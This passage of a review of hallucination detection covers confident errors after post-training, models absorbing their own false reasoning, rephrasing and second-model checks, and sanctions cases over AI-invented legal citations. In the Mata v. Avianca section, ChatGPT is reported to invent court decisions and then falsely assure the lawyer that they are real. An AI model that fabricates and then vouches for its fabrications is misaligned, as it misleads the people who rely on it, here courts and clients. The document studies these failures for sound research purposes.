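Tan and colleagues leave the causes open but suggest misconceptions in the training text as one possibility. Ganesh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, while errors on Med-HALT were much more likely to vary. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the design of the questions rather than a search of the training text for the mistakes.

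Popular misconceptions can't explain every repeated error. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that high-confidence errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages receive between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Few people would spread myths about the more obscure of these subjects. Chauhan describes another way an answer can become stable: when asked for an obscure person's occupation, a model sometimes falls back on a common answer to that type of question, such as "politician", and repeats it with high probability. This can happen even if the training text contains no false statement about that person.

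#### Post-training that sharpens confidence

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Huang and colleagues tested how post-training changes a model's confidence by comparing five base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95 percent.

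The base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. High-confidence right answers also increased, but by much less. By these counts, the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong rose from 3 or 4 percent to between 11 and 26 percent.

Huang and colleagues then drew ten samples for each high-confidence error at temperature 0.7. In the post-trained models, the false answer was the same in all ten samples for 68.4 percent of the errors. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones. The 0.51 is probably specific to high-confidence answers, because Tan and colleagues measured at least 0.82 for other post-trained models on errors that varied between samples.

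Resampling and revision removed few of these errors. In a test on Llama 3 8B, a vote among ten samples removed 22 of 324 high-confidence errors. Asking the model to reconsider its answer removed 16, but the model kept only 81 percent of its correct answers.

The chat format accounts for only part of the increase. On three models, the researchers gave the post-trained version the same plain prompts as the base model, and it still made 4 to 14 times as many high-confidence errors. They attribute the rest to preference training, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A common training objective sets no limit on this difference, so a model that lacks the relevant fact can still improve its training score by becoming more certain.

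To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues limited how far training could widen the difference. After eight passes through the training data, a model trained with this limit made 35 percent fewer high-confidence errors than one trained with the standard objective. After one pass, the reduction was at most 11 percent, so the limit mattered most when training was unusually long.

These results are good evidence that post-training is a cause, but they don't show that most errors become impossible to detect. High-confidence errors made up only about 5 to 16 percent of the post-trained models' errors on these questions.

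#### Learning from their own false statements

Reasoning models may also learn errors from text they write during training. Developers often reward such a model for a correct final answer without checking its reasoning. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Mount Everest. The model writes that the mountain is in Arizona, retracts the claim and then answers correctly. The reward raises the probability of the whole text, including the claim about Arizona.

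Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models this way and collected false statements from the rewarded reasoning. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model chose the false option before and after the reward. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, but by only 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

Withdrawing a statement made almost no difference, with an average gap of 0.08 points between withdrawn statements and the rest. In another test, the models became 7.23 percentage points less likely to choose "none of the above" when the false statement was among the options. They were therefore both more likely to choose the error and less likely to reject it.

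The comparison with unrewarded statements is good evidence that the reward caused the change, but the study doesn't show how many repeated errors in ordinary text arise this way. Atmakuru and Goyal caution that a model that chooses a false option may not write the same falsehood unprompted, although they found that the rewarded statements became more probable as free text.

### Rephrasing the question

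Some errors repeat only while the wording of the question stays the same. GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime and gave false divisors such as 7 and 13. When Zhang, Li and colleagues (*SAC3*, 2023) reworded the question as "Is the number 3691 prime?", the model correctly answered yes.

The SAC3 method has a model write ten versions of a question and filter out any whose meaning has changed. The model under test answers each version, and another prompt compares every new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions because "no" to one version can mean the same as "yes" to another.

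Rephrasing the questions raised the AUROC from 0.66 for ordinary resampling to 0.99 on a set of prime-number questions, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on questions about whether a state ever had a senator from a particular college. These tests were too easy, because every number in the first set was prime and the right answer to every question in the second was no. A model that tended to say yes to any rephrased question about primes would score almost perfectly without doing any arithmetic.

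Two sets of open questions give a more realistic estimate. Rephrasing raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Natural Questions. Most of the benefit came from the first few rephrasings.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and SimpleQA questions, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings without adding any information. With ten paraphrases per question, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62 percent of the questions that the model had first got wrong. For another 36 percent, no variation did, and the model never expressed uncertainty. Adding more paraphrases changed these proportions little.

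Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors confabulations, although Chauhan uses the word for answers that change. Persistent errors are not always self-consistent. A model can give a different wrong date for each wording of a question, and a re-check would then flag the date even though no wording produces the right one.

Even when rephrasing can recover the right answer, the user may not be able to identify it. In the typical recoverable case, Gemma answered only 17 percent of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama only 13 percent, so a majority vote would often choose a wrong answer. Methods that rely on uncertainty corrected 29.5 percent of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9 percent of the persistent ones.

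When Kim and colleagues added a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of confident, persistent errors fell from 36 to 4 percent. Most of these errors moved into the uncertain group, but a question entered that group if the model expressed uncertainty under even one variation. The figures also exclude questions that the model first answered correctly, so they don't show how many right answers the prompt would make it withdraw. That number could be large, since the model in Tran's test withdrew most of its stable right answers when it was free to abstain.

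### Asking a second model

If two models learned different mistakes, one can expose errors that the other repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this difference to improve their probe. They fed Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's internal activity. For repeated errors on science questions, the probe on Qwen 2.5 7B alone had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding Llama 3.2 3B raised it to 0.85, and adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.88. The second model's size seems to have mattered as well as its difference from the first, because adding Qwen 2.5 72B, from the same family, raised it to 0.87.

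Zhang and colleagues had mixed results when a second model answered the rephrased questions. Using Guanaco 33B raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 on Natural Questions. On the senator questions, Guanaco helped flag only 46 percent of the false answers, and the smaller Falcon 7B only 21 percent, because both models often declined to answer. A second model therefore needs knowledge of the subject as well as different training.

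#### Why the estimates of shared errors disagree

Ding found much more overlap between providers than Tan and colleagues did. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both failed on 15 of 46 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of those (67 percent). GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the 14 questions both failed, and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12.

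Much of the gap comes from the percentages having different denominators. Tan and colleagues divided by all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions that the second model answered correctly, while Ding divided only by the number of questions that both models got wrong. Judging by its average accuracy, GPT-4.1 probably missed about 24 of the 46 questions. If so, Haiku shared about 42 percent of GPT-4.1's errors and Opus about 25 percent. These figures are closer to 9.6 percent but still well above it.

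The type of question explains some of the rest. A multiple-choice question has only three wrong options, so two models can easily choose the same one by accident. Ding calculated that chance alone would make GPT-4.1 and Haiku match on 31 percent of their shared failures, given how often each model chose each letter. An open question allows many more wrong answers. The second model in the Tan study also had to repeat the error in every sample, while Ding compared only majority answers. GPQA is so hard that both of Ding's models often failed, whereas the much larger Llama could probably answer many of the questions that Qwen got wrong.

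Preferences for particular letters can also make errors look more similar than they are. Ali (2026) studied 24 models in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that letter preference was the largest shared pattern beyond overall skill. But this pattern depended mainly on one very small model, and Ding's calculation already allows for letter preferences. The overlap with Haiku and Sonnet was so large that it was unlikely to be chance, but the overlap with Opus could have been.

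The two findings are therefore compatible. On open factual questions, a stronger second model should expose many errors that the first one repeats. On difficult questions where both models lack the answer, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

#### Choosing the second model

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they more often chose the same answer if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. Two closely related Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, which makes it harder to find a second model that is both accurate and likely to make different errors.

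Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula for weighing accuracy against difference. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Then

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 20 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 4 percent. That share rises to 9.8 percent if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, and to 8.2 percent if the correlation is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model accepts only 10 percent of false claims, the share is 6.3 percent. In this example, choosing a more accurate second model helps more than choosing a less similar one.

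Those correlations match the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one type of probe. In their study, 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters judged a fixed set of true and false claims. Choosing the second model from another family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. When they used the models' written verdicts instead, up to 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false.

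Judging a fixed claim is a weaker test than answering an open question. Two models that both wrongly accept "The bridge closed to cars in 1974" might give different years if asked when it closed. This is a reason to have the second model answer the question without seeing the claim, as in the separate prompts of Chain-of-Verification.

When models judge a claim, the user can also show them its opposite. For example, Gorbett and colleagues pair the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models accepted in writing. The test misses the remaining cases, in which at least one model accepts the false claim and consistently rejects the true one.

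### Looking the fact up

A document can supply a fact that neither model has learned, but a search may not find the right document. Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia and found that many persistent errors became stable right answers. Other persistent errors became unstable, because different wordings of the same question retrieved different passages. A re-check that repeats the search with a new wording could flag these errors, which re-checking could not flag without the passages.

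Kim and colleagues also found that methods that added outside information corrected only about 20 percent of the persistent errors they detected, while methods that used only the model's existing knowledge corrected almost none. As in Tran's experiment with retrieved sentences, the result depends on whether the added text contains the missing fact.

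## Reports from practice: courts, engineering and medicine

Anyone can look up whether a court decision exists, so lawsuits give unusually clear evidence of what happens when people use AI programs to check AI-written text. In three American cases, judges established which citations were false and questioned the lawyers about their methods. The lawyers had asked a program to confirm that the text was accurate or to check it for errors. None of them described a re-check in the strict sense, in which a model writes a claim again and someone compares the versions.

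### *Mata v. Avianca*: asking whether a case is real

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. He asked ChatGPT for court decisions supporting this argument, and it invented them.

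Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) lists six invented decisions. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, the names of three real judges and a page reference in the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of the US appeals courts. The docket number and the page reference belong to other cases.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It answered that the cases were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. Both answers matched ChatGPT's earlier text and each other, so comparing the answers would have revealed no conflict. A tendency to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests could explain the first answer but not the second, because the second question suggested that the other cases were fake.

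The case is only weak evidence that these answers led to the filing. The screenshots have no dates. Schwartz's first affidavit implied that he had asked before submitting the cases, but he later declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was invented. Castel treated the conflicting accounts as evidence of bad faith. The case is still good evidence that in 2023 ChatGPT confirmed its own inventions.

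Another of Schwartz's requests came closer to regeneration. *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his request to see the court's opinion in *Varghese* and ChatGPT's reply, "Certainly!" The request made the model write about the case again, but a re-check also requires looking for conflicts in the new text, which the lawyers did not do. When the court ordered them to produce the decisions, they submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

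The *Varghese* excerpt contradicted itself. It began with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Scaria Varghese, but went on to describe the claims of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. It also placed his bankruptcy under two different chapters of the Bankruptcy Code. A careful reader could have caught these conflicts without a second sample.

A proper re-check might also have exposed the case as fake. Schwartz could have started several new conversations and asked in each who sued, why, and how the court ruled, without supplying the details he already had. The answers would probably have varied, although naming the case in a question implies that it exists.

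Schwartz also tried a simpler check, searching for *Varghese* by its citation, which correctly turned up nothing. He told the court that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Avianca's lawyers then listed seven decisions that they could not find, and the court could not find them either. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges named on the invented opinions.

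### *Noland v. Land of the Free*: passing the brief to other models

Amir Mostafavi, who represented the plaintiff in the employment case *Noland v. Land* (2025), told the California Court of Appeal that he had written drafts, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

Of the 23 quotations from court decisions in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, which made the errors harder to spot than in *Mata*. For example, the brief quoted a passage on repeated motions for summary judgment from *Schimmel v. Levin*, but that decision never mentions summary judgment. It quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", though neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the decision. At least one cited case, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, seems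 not to exist.

In *Noland*, other models reviewed the finished text. This was an external check, but it apparently didn't compare the quotations with the published decisions. A second model may let the invented passage from *Schimmel* through because it hasn't memorized the decision's exact words and the passage is plausible, even if it never learned the same false quotation.

In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, names the checking programs as Claude, Gemini and Grok and writes that the programs amplified each other's fabrications. The court named all four programs as tools Mostafavi had relied on, so a checking program may have added some of the false quotations. But in its account of his process, the court doesn't trace any quotation to a particular program or describe the results of the checks. It is clearer that 21 false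 quotations remained at the end.

Checking the quotations by regenerating them would have been harder than checking dates, because a quotation must be exact word for word. The better comparison methods look for agreement in meaning and ignore wording, so they could pass a misquotation that kept the general sense. Requiring identical words would flag many genuine quotations too, because a model may be able to state what a decision held without being able to reproduce its wording. The only dependable check is to compare the quotation with the decision itself, and the court noted that reading the cases would have exposed the errors.

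The court fined Mostafavi $10,000. It awarded no sanctions to the other side's lawyers, partly because they had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them.

### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*: three rounds of AI review

In *Opinion and Order*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote about Steven Feldman, a lawyer who described an even longer series of automated checks. Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark lawsuit. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. A lawyer for another defendant also found eight real cases that did not contain the words Feldman had attributed to them.

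Feldman said he found cases through Google and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then had AI check the brief again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

He had told the other defendant's lawyer that his tools could not verify Westlaw citations and "did not flag the inaccuracies". If a program cannot look up a citation, the lack of a warning is no evidence that the citation is correct, and three rounds of checking with the same limitation would add little.

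Feldman also claimed that the automated citation check had introduced errors that he mistook for corrections. If he was right, the check made harmful changes like those in the revision experiments. But Failla found this explanation incoherent and did not believe it. She concluded that AI had generated the false citations and that Feldman had never properly verified them. The case therefore shows that errors remained after the reviews he described, but it doesn't show that the reviews caused them.

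Two later filings contained more errors, even though Feldman knew the court was examining his citations. In one, he attributed a quotation from an article about the *Mata* decision to the decision itself. He said he had used NotebookLM, Google's AI program, to confirm that his text correctly referred to his information. In the other, he cited a nonexistent *Himmelstein* decision involving Comcast.

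Feldman blamed the *Himmelstein* error on a final verification of the citations, but Failla concluded that AI had produced it. Comparing documents would have caught the error, because Feldman had cited the right case in an earlier letter to the court, and his new brief referred to the pages of his opponent's brief that cited it correctly.

Failla struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment against the company because of its lawyer's conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) dates the ruling to 5 February 2026.

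### Why sanctions do not give a failure rate

These rulings show that false citations can survive an AI check, and they give some idea of how. They can't show how often this happens, because judges don't see the citations that lawyers delete after a model identifies them as false.

The number of court rulings on invented cases doesn't show how well a check works unless we also know how many faulty drafts were checked. Suppose 1,000 lawyers have drafts that cite an invented case, and their check catches 90 percent of them. That leaves 100 faulty briefs, and if one in ten leads to a ruling, there will be ten rulings. There would also be ten if only 100 lawyers had such drafts and their check caught none.

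Some failures also leave no record because nobody notices them. In *Noland*, the court found the fabrications after the opposing lawyers had apparently missed them. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* quotes *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, in which the court urged lawyers to report citation errors because they might otherwise "persist undetected". The number of rulings therefore depends partly on how carefully opponents and judges read.

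The descriptions of the checks are less reliable than the findings about the citations. A judge can look up a citation, but usually has to rely on the lawyer's account of what a program was asked to do. Lawyers facing sanctions have a reason to appear careful. Schwartz gave two incompatible accounts, and Failla rejected much of Feldman's. Saved prompts and replies would be better evidence, especially with dates, which Schwartz's screenshots lacked.

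### Comparing repeated answers about bridges

Engineers in Japan have tested a procedure that compares repeated answers. In *Case study on detecting LLM hallucinations based on self-consistency across multiple responses*, Kobayashi, Fujisawa and colleagues (2026) considered using language models to support decisions in routine road bridge inspections and in emergency investigations after disasters. They wanted a way to check answers without preparing correct ones in advance, which would be especially useful in an emergency.

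They compared the answers using natural language inference and Sentence-BERT, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Inference is better at catching contradictions, such as two answers that give different widths for the same crack. Similarity is more useful for finding an answer that has drifted to another subject, since it may not contradict anything.

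Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that the approach might detect differing numbers, inconsistent technical terms, logical conflicts and irrelevant content, but cautioned that this depended on the conditions of their study. Two answers can use different names for the same part of a bridge and both be right, so an engineer still has to decide whether each difference is an error.

The procedure could not detect incorrect information that appeared in every answer. Tan and colleagues measured the same limitation on science and trivia questions, but here a missed error could affect a decision about a damaged bridge. If every answer gave the same wrong width for a crack, an inspector would need to measure the crack or consult the inspection record to discover the error.

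The study tested whether the method could work, so it doesn't show whether inspectors who used it would make better decisions. Finding out would require comparing inspectors' decisions with and without the check, and measuring the time they spent on false alarms.

### Medicine and the need for expert review

Medical exam questions, such as those Ganesh and colleagues used, give only a limited idea of how well a re-check would work in a clinic. Exam questions have answer keys and fixed options, while a summary of a patient's visit has neither, so a clinician would have to check the summary against the patient's record or what was said during the visit.

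The clinician would also have to read sentences that the check did not flag. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and a re-check performs as it did for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Right claims | 133 | 817 | 950 |

A clinician who reviewed only the 167 flagged claims would find 34 errors and could measure the check's precision, about 20 percent, but would learn nothing about the 16 errors the check missed. Even a clinician who also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged claims would find only about two errors, with a 13 percent chance of finding none. A small field study could therefore easily make a check look safer than it is.

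Omissions need a separate check. If a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, SelfCheckGPT would not flag the omission even if all 20 new samples mentioned the allergy, because it scores only the sentences in the original text. Looking for claims in the samples that the original lacks could reveal the omission. But if every version leaves out the allergy, that information can come only from the patient, the medical record or someone who knows the patient.
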